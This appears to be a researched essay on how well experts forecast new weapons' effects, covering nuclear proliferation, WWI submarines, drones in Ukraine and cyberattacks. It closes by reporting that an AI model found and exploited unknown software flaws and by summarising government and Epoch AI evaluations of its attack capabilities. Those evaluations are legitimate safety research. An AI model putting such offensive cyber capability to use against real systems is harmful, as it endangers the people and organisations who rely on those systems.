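Yusuf surveyed some sixty years of forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts and found that they were far too pessimistic overall, especially those by the independent experts. In 1962 the British writer Leonard Beaton and John Maddox argued that the right incentives could dissuade many capable countries from building a bomb. In 1966, two years after China's first test, Beaton suggested that there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Forecasts also became more pessimistic after India's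 test in 1974. American intelligence had named one country in 1966 as likely to build a bomb in the next several years, but in 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) listed ten that had the potential and the incentive.

Every country that built the bomb had appeared beforehand on at least one forecaster's list of candidates, but the lists were so long that this is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. By Yusuf's count, there would be at least 19 nuclear powers today if every country that forecasters once considered a leading candidate had built the bomb.

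### Why intelligence analysts overpredicted

Jonas Schneider, a researcher on nuclear policy, examined twelve declassified American assessments of worldwide proliferation from 1957 to 1991 for *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty, 2020). He counted only statements that events could prove wrong, such as that a country "will" or "is likely to" build a bomb, and left out statements that it "might". None of the assessments was right about every country. Eight strongly overestimated how many would seek or acquire nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated the number, and one made errors that balanced out.

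He argues that forecasts were too high because analysts knew much more about what countries could do than about what they wanted. Satellite images and trade records can show that a country has a reactor, but a reactor can serve a power station or a weapons programme, and the government may not have decided which it wants. When analysts had no good evidence of a government's intentions, they inferred them from its technical progress. As a result, they counted countries that did not want the bomb and underestimated how long it would take to build one, because owning the equipment is much easier than running a successful weapons programme.

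The pattern of errors fits this explanation fairly well. In the 1960s many of the suspects were American allies, where diplomats and agents could find out what governments intended, and the estimates improved. In 1960 analysts reported that neither West Germany nor Sweden planned to build a bomb, although both had the necessary industry. They continued to overestimate India, whose intentions they knew little about. From the 1970s most suspects were developing countries where the United States had fewer sources, and the overestimates returned. In 1982 analysts concluded that an Argentine plant's only practical use would be making nuclear explosives, which Argentina never tried to make.

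An internal review in 1985 reached much the same conclusion as Schneider. It found that analysts had projected how soon each country could produce enough material for a bomb, which gave proliferation "an air of technological inevitability". This is strong support because the reviewers had access to the intelligence agencies' own work, whereas Schneider acknowledges that an outsider can only infer how the analysts reasoned. He also cites a study by Alexander Bollfrass that found American assessments much more accurate when the study counted judgments about existing nuclear activities as well as forecasts. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American intelligence, describes an uneven record in which analysts overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'.

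### The first Soviet test

The most famous underestimate concerned the Soviet Union. In 1945 Groves thought the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who supervised the American project from Washington, had estimated three or four years. They reasoned that the science was no secret and that any country with good technical resources could catch up.

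American intelligence chose a date between these two. The table, based on Yusuf, compares several of its forecasts with the outcome.

| Country | Year of forecast | Expected first test | Actual first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 1949 |
| Soviet Union | 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | 1949 |
| China | 1957 | After 1967 | 1964 |
| China | 1960 | 1962 to 1964 | 1964 |
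| India | 1963 | 1967 or 1968 | 1974 |

Five days before the Soviet test of August 1949, analysts circulated a report repeating the forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. Nobody doubted that Stalin wanted the bomb, so the analysts only had to estimate how fast his scientists could work. But they did not know how much Soviet spies had learned at Los Alamos, or how much uranium the Soviet Union had obtained from Germany and eastern Europe.

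After this surprise, American forecasters tended to overestimate Soviet forces. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Many people credit the warnings for the small number of nuclear states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The United States also protects its allies, which gives them less reason to want a bomb of their own. If the warnings led to these measures, and the measures worked, then the warnings helped prevent the proliferation they predicted.

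There is good evidence that warnings led to the treaty. After China's test, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to study the problem. In January 1965 it reported that if India and Japan responded with bombs of their own, nobody could stop the spread, though the CIA had told the committee that the outlook was much less alarming. According to Schneider, the report persuaded Johnson, after some delay, to give priority to an agreement with the Soviet Union, even if that meant giving up a plan for joint nuclear forces with European allies. Similar warnings after India's test in 1974 led the United States to bring the main exporters of nuclear technology together to agree on limits.

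It is harder to show that many more countries would have built the bomb without the treaty. Some forecasts covered periods that ended too early for the treaty to explain why they were wrong. Kennedy's forecast was for 1964, four years before the treaty existed. The American estimates of 1957 and 1958 covered the next ten years, which had passed by the time countries could sign the treaty, and Schneider finds that both clearly predicted too much proliferation.

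American alliances might explain those early errors, but the main guarantees were already in place when the forecasts were made. The United States had promised to defend western Europe in 1949 and signed a security treaty with Japan in 1951. According to Yusuf, analysts wrote in 1960 that European countries would probably do without their own bombs as long as they trusted American protection. Forecasters who knew about the guarantees and still predicted a rush for the bomb gave them too little weight, and their warnings did not cause the restraint that followed.

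Sweden is a useful test because it had no formal American guarantee. It ran a secret nuclear weapons research programme in the 1950s and 1960s, while public opposition to the weapons grew. It eventually ended the programme and signed the treaty, which may have confirmed a choice Swedish politicians were already making. Argentina and Brazil did not build the bomb either, although they stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, all built it.

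Taiwan and South Korea are the strongest candidates for a self-defeating forecast. Both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s, and both gave way when the United States, alarmed by India's test, put heavy pressure on them. Schneider uses Taiwan as an example of American overprediction, because analysts wrote in 1974 that it would "probably" have a bomb by the mid-1980s. That forecast may have been reasonable at the time. Schneider says his overall findings hold after allowing for American efforts to stop proliferation, but he does not explain how he made the allowance.

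On this evidence, the warnings probably prevented a few countries from building the bomb, but they do not account for the difference between nine nuclear states and Kennedy's 25. Most capable countries seem never to have wanted the bomb enough to pay for it and accept the political consequences. A mistaken warning can also do great harm. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of mistaken intelligence that it was actively developing nuclear and other weapons.

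### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a scientific audience in New York what he considered certain to happen if governments failed to restrict nuclear weapons. Within six years at most, he said, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs, and within ten years "some of those bombs are going off".

Snow's forecast was conditional, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they went on testing underground, the two largest powers built thousands more weapons, and China got the bomb on the schedule Snow had predicted. Most of what he feared happened, but the explosions he called a "certainty" did not, and it is fair to count that as a serious error.

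His error does not show that the danger was small. Yusuf writes that events have so far vindicated the optimists, because modest proliferation has not led to a nuclear strike. But if the probability of nuclear war is $p$ in every year, independently of other years, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is

$$P(\text{no war}) = (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to the 81 years from 1945 to 2026.

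| Probability of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | about 1 in 5,000 |

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent. They are even stronger evidence against Snow's forecast, since a 90 percent chance of war within ten years implies a yearly risk of about 21 percent. But they barely distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. Someone who first thought those two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. The difference matters because the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years is about 10 percent at the lower rate and 63 percent at the higher one.

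A war that killed everyone would also leave nobody to do this calculation, so anyone doing it will find that no such war has happened. This weakens the evidence about human extinction more than the evidence about nuclear war in general, since most nuclear wars would leave some people alive.

The yearly risk has not been constant either. Most of it probably came in a few crises, and what people knew during those crises is better evidence of the risk than a count of peaceful years. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president had put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, as he had been about proliferation, and his estimate may have included non-nuclear war. But if the chance of nuclear war was one in three, those two weeks alone would add about 0.4 percentage points to the average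 yearly risk since 1945.

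## Submarines and small drones: weapons that did more than many experts expected

Between the wars, forecasters expected gas attacks on cities, but these never came. Naval experts had made the opposite mistake in 1914, when many thought no civilised country would use submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. Germany began doing so in February 1915. About a century later, several scholars argued that drones had not revolutionised war, shortly before small, cheap drones became the main cause of casualties in Ukraine.

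### Conan Doyle's eight submarines

Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, wrote the story "Danger!" in the spring of 1914. According to *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (1996), he had already warned naval leaders and newspaper editors about submarines, and they had apparently ignored him. In the story, Norland, a small country losing a war with Britain, uses its eight submarines to attack merchant ships bound for British ports. Within weeks the British are close to starvation and agree to an armistice.

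The Strand Magazine published the story in July 1914 with replies from naval experts, and BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* quotes some of them. Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not think any civilised nation would torpedo "unarmed and defenceless merchant ships". Admiral William Henderson thought such attacks would "only recoil on the heads of the perpetrators". The literary scholar Peter Buitenhuis, quoted on a web page about Conan Doyle's earlier article *Great Britain and the Next War*, wrote that all seven experts scorned the story. That seems too strong, because one of them, Arnold White, agreed that the food supply was the British Empire's weak point.

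Ministers had heard a similar warning from John Fisher, a retired head of the Royal Navy. Fisher (1913) argued in a June memorandum that submarines would keep large warships and trade out of the Mediterranean. He later explained that submarines would sink merchant ships instead of capturing them, because a submarine had no spare sailors to take a captured ship into port and no room for prisoners. On Christmas Day, Churchill (1913), then the minister in charge of the navy, sent three senior admirals a minute about a submarine paper by Fisher. A week later he told Fisher he did not believe a civilised power would ever sink merchant ships in this way.

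Some people had doubted what submarines could do. H. G. Wells, who often predicted new weapons well, saw few uses for them outside harbours and narrow waters, according to *War in the Underseas*. Admiral Percy Scott went to the other extreme and told readers of The Times that the day of the battleship was over. But Fitzgerald, Henderson and Churchill based their doubts on how they expected governments to behave, and that was their main error.

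### Why Germany used them

Under the traditional prize rules, a warship could stop and search a merchant ship, and take it into port if it carried supplies for the enemy's war effort. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its best protection, and even a small gun on a merchant ship could sink it. Germany therefore had a strong military reason to attack without warning. It also had little to fear from retaliation in kind, because Britain had already driven German merchant ships from the oceans. Retaliation was a greater threat with gas, because each side could have attacked the other's cities.

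Germany threatened to destroy every British merchant ship in the waters around Britain from 18 February 1915. In May a German submarine torpedoed the liner Lusitania and killed almost 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. American anger led Germany to restrict its attacks, so the admirals were right that such a campaign would have damaging political consequences. In February 1917 Germany accepted those consequences and again attacked all merchant ships heading for Britain. The United States entered the war in April, partly for this reason, which supports Henderson's prediction that the attacks would end up harming the attackers.

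By the official British count, enemy action destroyed almost 13 million gross tons (a measure of ships' internal volume) of Allied and neutral merchant shipping during the war. Submarines sank most of it.

| Year | Merchant shipping lost to enemy action (million gross tons) |
|---|---|
| 1914, from August | 0.3 |
| 1915 | 1.3 |
| 1916 | 2.3 |
| 1917 | 6.2 |
| 1918, to November | 2.7 |

Monthly shipping losses rose from about 369,000 tons in January 1917 to 881,000 in April, the worst month of the war. The number of German submarines grew only slightly in those three months, so most of the increase came from the new orders. This is good evidence that even experts who knew exactly what a submarine could do would have forecast the losses badly if they misjudged what governments would allow.

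Conan Doyle correctly predicted that a country would be willing to attack merchant ships with submarines, but he overestimated how well the submarines would perform. In his story, eight of them defeated Britain in weeks, whereas Germany had more than a hundred in early 1917 and failed. He also overestimated how long Germany would need. In February 1915 he thought the Germans might have been able to use his idea if they had had five more years, according to The New York Times' *Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine Raids* (1915), but they came close to succeeding in two.

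German newspapers claimed that the story had given Germany the idea, and in 1917 the German navy secretary called Conan Doyle the only prophet of the economic war. If the newspapers were right, his warning helped cause the harm it predicted. His biographer Daniel Stashower thinks this unlikely, and the Germans had an obvious propaganda motive for crediting one of Britain's best-loved authors.

### Convoys

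John Jellicoe, one of the three admirals who had received Churchill's minute in 1913, was head of the Royal Navy by April 1917. That month he told an American admiral that Germany would win unless the shipping losses stopped soon. By some estimates, Britain had only a few weeks' supply of food.

The navy had resisted putting merchant ships into convoys, partly because it thought it had too few escorts. Its weekly returns listed about 2,500 arrivals at British ports and as many departures, but these counts included small coastal vessels. Only about 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week, few enough to protect.

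Convoys worked mainly by making ships harder to find. A submarine crew was not much more likely to spot forty ships sailing together than a single ship, so grouping ships left most of the ocean empty. Escorts and airships then threatened any submarine that did find a convoy. The navy began introducing ocean convoys in May 1917, and submarines sank fewer than one in a hundred of the ships that sailed in them. Total losses fell to about 380,000 tons a month in the last quarter of 1917 and about 250,000 a month in 1918.

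### What the drone sceptics argued

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected three common claims about drones: that they favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. By then many commentators believed that drones were transforming war. They pointed above all to Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia in 2020 in Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed mountain region, where Azerbaijan had used Turkish and Israeli drones.

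Their argument starts from the competition between aircraft trying to hide and air defences trying to find them. Since the 1960s, better radar and missiles have made it very dangerous for any aircraft to be detected. Large drones are slow, and enemies can jam their operators' radio links. To survive, these drones need other forces to suppress the enemy's radar and missiles, and skilled people to coordinate the attack.

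Azerbaijan had that help. Turkey provided electronic warfare units and advice, Azerbaijani forces used decoys to expose Armenian air defences, and special forces marked targets with lasers. Armenia had placed its air defences too far forward and moved troops in the open by day. In the most important battle, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days to the city of Shusha and fought at close range in the streets. Fog kept drones from supporting them against Armenian armour.

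Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had also predicted, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defences could shoot them down. Four of the five sceptics who studied Nagorno-Karabakh titled another article *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, echoing Baldwin's remark about the bomber.

### Millions of small drones

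Russia accompanied its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with cyberattacks, but small drones did far more to change the fighting. The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which carries an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles showing its camera feed and flies the drone straight into a soldier or vehicle.

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, draws on 38 interviews. It reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. It also reports that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million in the year. The gap between the two figures suggests that the 4.5 million may partly describe what factories could make rather than what they did make.

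Jamming was the first widespread countermeasure. A jammer drowns out the radio signal between pilot and drone, but only on the frequencies it covers. In 2023 most FPV drones used two frequency bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Over the next two years manufacturers spread them across a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so armies needed many more jammers, and Molloy found that coverage along the front was still insufficient. Some drones now steer themselves for the last part of the flight. Others trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, from the Institute for the Study of War, cites a local official who said that in 2025 Russian drones, many of them on cables, covered every road into three Ukrainian towns.

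Both sides also try to destroy drones in flight, and Ukraine increasingly uses other drones to do this. Ukraine's commander-in-chief claims that the country now shoots down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). That figure covers fast long-range drones, so it does not measure how well soldiers at the front can protect themselves against small ones.

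### How many casualties drones cause

Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed in October 2026 that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Rushton 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). According to official figures for September in the same article, drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 cases in which Russians were killed or irrecoverably wounded, or 71 percent. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that drones carried out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Both percentages can be correct, because many strikes hit equipment or injure nobody.

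The ministry says that units record every hit on video and that a government agency checks it. But units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange the points for more drones and equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. The cameras may also bias the comparison, because a drone films its own attack, while nobody may see what an artillery shell or a mine does.

Estimates from outside the Ukrainian government are in the same range or higher. Harding (2025), in *West 'poorly equipped' for future drone wars*, reports that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, attributed 70 percent of Russian deaths and injuries to drones. Molloy gives about 80 percent. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentions estimates above 90 percent. These estimates are less independent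 than they look, because researchers depend heavily on Ukrainian officers and records. Medical evidence could provide a separate check, but *Pattern of blast injuries*, a review of the medical literature, found only a few studies of injuries from current wars, with little detail on what caused the explosions.

CSIS's casualty estimates give some reason to doubt the official totals. CSIS puts Russian casualties from all causes at 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026, including the missing and all the wounded. The Defence Ministry counted almost 34,000 from drones alone in March, excluding lighter wounds. Both can be right only if drones caused nearly every Russian casualty that month. More probably, the ministry's count is too high or CSIS's is too low. Drones very likely cause most casualties, but the evidence doesn't show whether the share is closer to 60 or 90 percent.

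The zone in which drones make movement deadly has also widened. In February 2025 Ukraine began a project to create one 10 to 15 kilometres deep, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw. RUSI reported that November that drones dominated 30 kilometres on either side of the front. CSIS estimated 20 to 40 kilometres in July 2026, and a Ukrainian military spokesman put it at 20 that September. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) gives about 16 to 32 kilometres on both sides. The figures vary partly because "kill zone" has no fixed definition, and a vehicle may be in danger much further back than a soldier on foot. The Ukrainian spokesman also said that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

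### Were the sceptics wrong?

Calcara and colleagues mostly assessed drones far larger than FPV drones, which weigh a few kilograms. A footnote limits their study to drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off and fly for long periods at medium altitude. Their forecast for these large drones held up well in Ukraine, where Turkish-made Bayraktar drones destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion but largely disappeared from the front as Russian air defences recovered.

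But they went further than their evidence when they urged governments to be cautious about "shifting toward cheap and small platforms", because they had not studied how such drones would perform in large numbers. They did acknowledge that they had examined only the current generation of drones and that technology was changing quickly. The Islamic State group had also given an early sign of what small drones could do when it dropped grenades from shop-bought ones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017.

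They also put too much weight on how easily drones could be shot down. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* found that Ukraine's long-range attack drones did severe harm to Russia between June 2022 and January 2025, even though air defences could shoot them down. RUSI estimated that only about a tenth of strike drones reached their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. An army can tolerate such losses if its drones are cheap and built to fly once, though they would ruin an air force with expensive planes and trained crews.

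Of the three claims that Calcara and colleagues rejected, the claim that drones favour attackers still looks false, since the war has strongly favoured the defender. The claim that drones eliminate close combat is false if taken literally, because infantry still have to take and hold ground, but far fewer soldiers now get close enough to fight each other. The claim that drones help weaker states against stronger ones now has the most support. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered two or three casualties for each Ukrainian one during much of the war and nearly eight in the first half of 2026, which it attributes largely to Ukrainian drones. But Ukraine also received much foreign money and many weapons, so drones alone did not make up for its weakness.

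Scepticism about drones has continued since the war began. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield gradually and noted that people still piloted most of them. In Forces News' *Don't rely on drones to win future battles, Rusi warns UK military*, Justin Bronk of RUSI said that drones could not replace advanced weapons but could help them reach their targets. Others quoted in Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) think improvised drones have hidden the weaknesses of both armies and might matter less elsewhere. This argument has some merit, since Ukraine relied on FPV drones partly because it was short of artillery shells, and neither side controlled the air. An army with plenty of shells and aircraft might need small drones less, though it would still have to defend itself against them.

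### Quantity and new ways of use

*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article published by the US Army War College, attributes the effect of drones to "precision mass", meaning large numbers of cheap weapons that can each hit a chosen target. A single FPV drone carries a small charge over a short distance and often misses, so experts who assessed drones one at a time could easily conclude that they would not matter much.

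The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a large drone costs \$5 million and a small one costs \$500, and that only one small drone in fifty hits its target. For the price of the large drone, an army can buy 10,000 small ones and expect

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{50} = 200 \text{ hits}$$

To do as well, the large drone would have to survive long enough to make 200 successful attacks. If jamming halves the small drones' success rate, the army can compensate by sending twice as many. In the formula for expected harm, the number of uses $N$ can grow enough that total harm rises even while defenders stop most attacks.

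Armies also had to learn how to use so many drones. Ukraine formed drone assault companies in 2023 and a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024. It then combined its five most effective drone units in the project to create a kill zone. These units used drones to deny the enemy a whole area, which commanders had usually done with artillery and mines.

Quantity mattered less for submarines than for drones. Germany had 28 submarines at the start of the war and roughly four times as many in early 1917, a modest increase compared with the growth in drone production. Submarines were much cheaper than battleships, and Germany could risk losing many of them against a navy it could not defeat on the surface. They were slow underwater and helpless if a destroyer caught them on the surface. They became a serious threat to Britain when their crews no longer had to surface and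 search each ship.

### No quick victory

Neither weapon won a war quickly. In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the German naval staff, predicted that unrestricted submarine warfare would force Britain to make peace within five months. He estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons of it a month, and fear would drive away another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping, so Britain would lose

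$$\frac{5 \times 0.6 + 1.2}{10.75} \approx 39\%$$

Holtzendorff forecast the submarines' capability well. Between February and June 1917, the Allies and neutrals lost an average of 660,000 tons of shipping a month to all enemy action. His forecast of the effect was wrong because Britain adapted. It grew more food, used its remaining ships more efficiently and kept many neutral ships at sea, and then convoys reduced the losses. The German naval staff had thought the campaign could not fail. British admirals had also misjudged Germany, believing it would never attempt such a campaign.

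The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* makes a similar point about Ukraine. It cites the analyst Amos Fox, who calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take territory, hold it or protect the people who live there. This is too strong, because drones have helped Ukraine stop a larger army, and preventing an enemy from taking territory is a strategic result. Fox's argument is more convincing about conquest. In the first weeks of the invasion, before small drones were common, some forces advanced more than seven kilometres a day. Between February 2024 and January 2026, by CSIS's measurements, Russian troops advanced the 50 kilometres to the city of Pokrovsk at an average of about 70 metres a day.

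## Cyberattacks, from early warnings to the AI models of 2026

Unlike small drones, which did more in Ukraine than many experts had predicted, cyberattacks did much less. For about thirty years before Russia's invasion, officials and security experts had warned that hackers could cripple a country by shutting down its power, water, banks and communications, but nobody has yet done so. In April 2026, an AI model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws prompted a new round of warnings, and critics replied that they had heard such warnings before.

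### The electronic Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told a committee of the US Congress that American computers were almost defenceless and that an "electronic Pearl Harbor" was waiting to happen. Officials and journalists kept using the comparison with Japan's 1941 surprise attack for decades.

Think tanks and governments also rehearsed the disaster. *The Day After 2* (Sean Lawson, 2026) describes a series of cyber wargames that the research organisation RAND ran in the 1990s. In one, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a Middle East crisis. Later exercises and films included Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. Some took place in secret and others on live television, and Lawson considers a few little more than advertising for security companies.

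Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, gave the best-known version of the warning in October 2012. He told business executives in New York that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of large cities or shut down the power grid across much of the country. He said several such attacks at once could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that caused physical destruction and deaths. Panetta gave no date or probability, so no outcome could prove him wrong. He also wanted Congress to pass an infrastructure security bill that had stalled that summer.

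Forecasts about Ukraine were easier to check. As Russian troops gathered on the border in the winter of 2021–22, many analysts predicted that an invasion would come with cyberattacks more destructive than any before. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* quotes several of them. Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), thought a cyberattack would probably be Russia's first choice because it was fairly easy and cheap. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London think tank, found it hard to see why Russia would send tanks at all when missiles or "a destructive cyber onslaught" could force Ukraine to make concessions. CSIS compares this reasoning to that of interwar theorists who expected bombed civilians to make their governments surrender.

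### What Russian hackers did in Ukraine

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian military intelligence disrupted a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used, run by the American company Viasat. The attack also affected Viasat's customers elsewhere in Europe, including the operators of thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

Experts still disagree about whether the attack helped the invasion. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications", but later agreed with a spokeswoman who said there was no information that military communications had suffered. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022) quotes one analyst who called the attack perhaps the most strategically important cyber operation of any war, and another who thought it gave Russia no military advantage. Bateman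 considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack weakened communications at the front.

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian computers for eight years by then. The table shows the main operations that *Goodbye Cyberwar* (Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty, 2022) describes.

| Date | Russian operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Disrupted the election commission's computers | Backups protected the vote count |
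| 2015 | Cut off power in rural areas | Operators restored it by hand within six hours |
| 2016 | Cut off power in Kyiv | Operators restored it within 75 minutes |
| 2017 | Released the NotPetya malware | Massive economic damage in Ukraine and abroad |
| February 2022 | Disrupted the Viasat network | No measurable effect on Ukrainian military communications |
| April 2022 | Tried to cut off power again | Defenders removed the malware before it did anything |

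CSIS found that documented Russian intrusions rose by 75 percent around the start of the invasion of Ukraine, while their average severity fell. On its severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10 (massive deaths), no Russian operation against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020 had scored more than 5. Over the same period, Russia carried out 113 known cyber operations against all its rivals, and only one won a political concession. These figures leave out operations that nobody detected or made public, some of which may have succeeded.

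Bateman found that Russian cyberattacks fell sharply in number and effect within the first several weeks of the war. Russia also bombed and shelled the kinds of systems its hackers attacked, such as electricity, transport and communications. The physical weapons did at least hundreds of times more damage to almost all of these kinds of systems.

Some Western officials disagreed, including David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials who argued in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success of the war so far. That claim didn't require much success, because the Russian army had just failed to take Kyiv. Bateman points out that the two camps applied different standards. Sceptics asked whether hackers had paralysed Ukraine, while their opponents tended to count any sign that hackers and troops were working together.

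These studies cover only the early part of the war. In December 2023 Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone operator, and left millions of people without service for days. The attack was more serious than most of those in 2022, but it had no obvious effect on the fighting.

### Too slow, too weak or too volatile

Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty, who worked at a security research centre in Zurich, think that forecasters misunderstood how cyberattacks work. Hackers have to enter somebody else's system secretly and make it do things its owners did not intend. To do this well, they must study the system, usually for months or years. An attacker who wants to act quickly therefore has to settle for a weaker effect or risk losing control of the result, while one who wants a powerful effect has to prepare for longer or accept less control. Operations tend to be too slow, too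 weak or too volatile to be of much use in a war.

Russia's operations fit this account fairly well. The attacks on the power grid took a long time to prepare and caused blackouts that lasted a few hours. In 2022 the hackers were rushed, and they mostly defaced websites, overloaded them with traffic or deleted data. The Viasat attack was more ambitious, and its effects spread to countries that Russia was not fighting.

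The forecasters' main mistake was to expect disaster because Ukraine's networks had weaknesses and Russian hackers could get into them. They were broadly right about what the hackers could do, but they overestimated how much damage each intrusion would cause, how much of that damage defenders would fail to stop, and how useful hacking would be to an army that already had missiles.

Ukraine's defence was also stronger than most forecasters had expected. Ukrainians had learned from years of attacks, and foreign governments and technology companies gave them unprecedented help. A country with less experience and less foreign help might have suffered more, which complicates the argument that cyberattacks are weak by nature. Some experts who had predicted cyberwar said afterwards that defenders had neutralised the attacks in time. The attack on the grid in April 2022 supports this explanation,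 since somebody found the malware before it worked. But Bateman also blames Russia's shortage of hackers, who could keep up a useful pace for only a few weeks, and the Russian army's poor use of intelligence. Bateman doubts that the operations would have been much more valuable even if several of these factors had been reversed.

### NotPetya

NotPetya is the strongest evidence against the sceptics. Russian hackers released it in June 2017 to attack Ukraine. It spread by itself between computers and made the data on them permanently unreadable. It soon reached companies around the world, including some in Russia, and the White House assessed the total damage at more than \$10 billion.

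Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty treat NotPetya as an exception that supports their argument. The hackers lost control of it. It did significant damage to Ukraine's economy, but it also cost Russia money and brought sanctions, and Ukraine did not change its pro-Western policy.

This is a good argument about whether cyberattacks serve the attacker's purposes, but it is less reassuring about how much harm they can do. The hackers' loss of control did not help the companies that lost their data. Similarly, gas was of little use against soldiers with masks, but it killed thousands of civilians at Halabja. A threat model limited to attacks that make strategic sense would leave out the most expensive cyberattack of its time.

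Criminals need less control over their attacks. In 2021 a gang attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, malware that locks a victim's data until someone pays. The company closed its pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, for several days. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty predicted that ransomware would remain a serious nuisance because criminals care little about when an attack takes effect.

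### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had, on its own, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme with up to \$100 million in credits, so they could repair important software before attackers had comparable tools.

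Anthropic had also forecast Mythos's effects. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately telling senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Outsiders could check the claims about capability at once, but would have to wait to check this forecast.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests of the model by the British government's AI Security Institute. Mythos continued the steady improvement of earlier models on short exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It did significantly better than earlier models on longer simulations of an attack on a whole network. It completed one of these attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed that attack.

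In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) as separate steps, both of which an attacker needs to complete.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos and that the release of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of them had used scores from an early version of Mythos, and that other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

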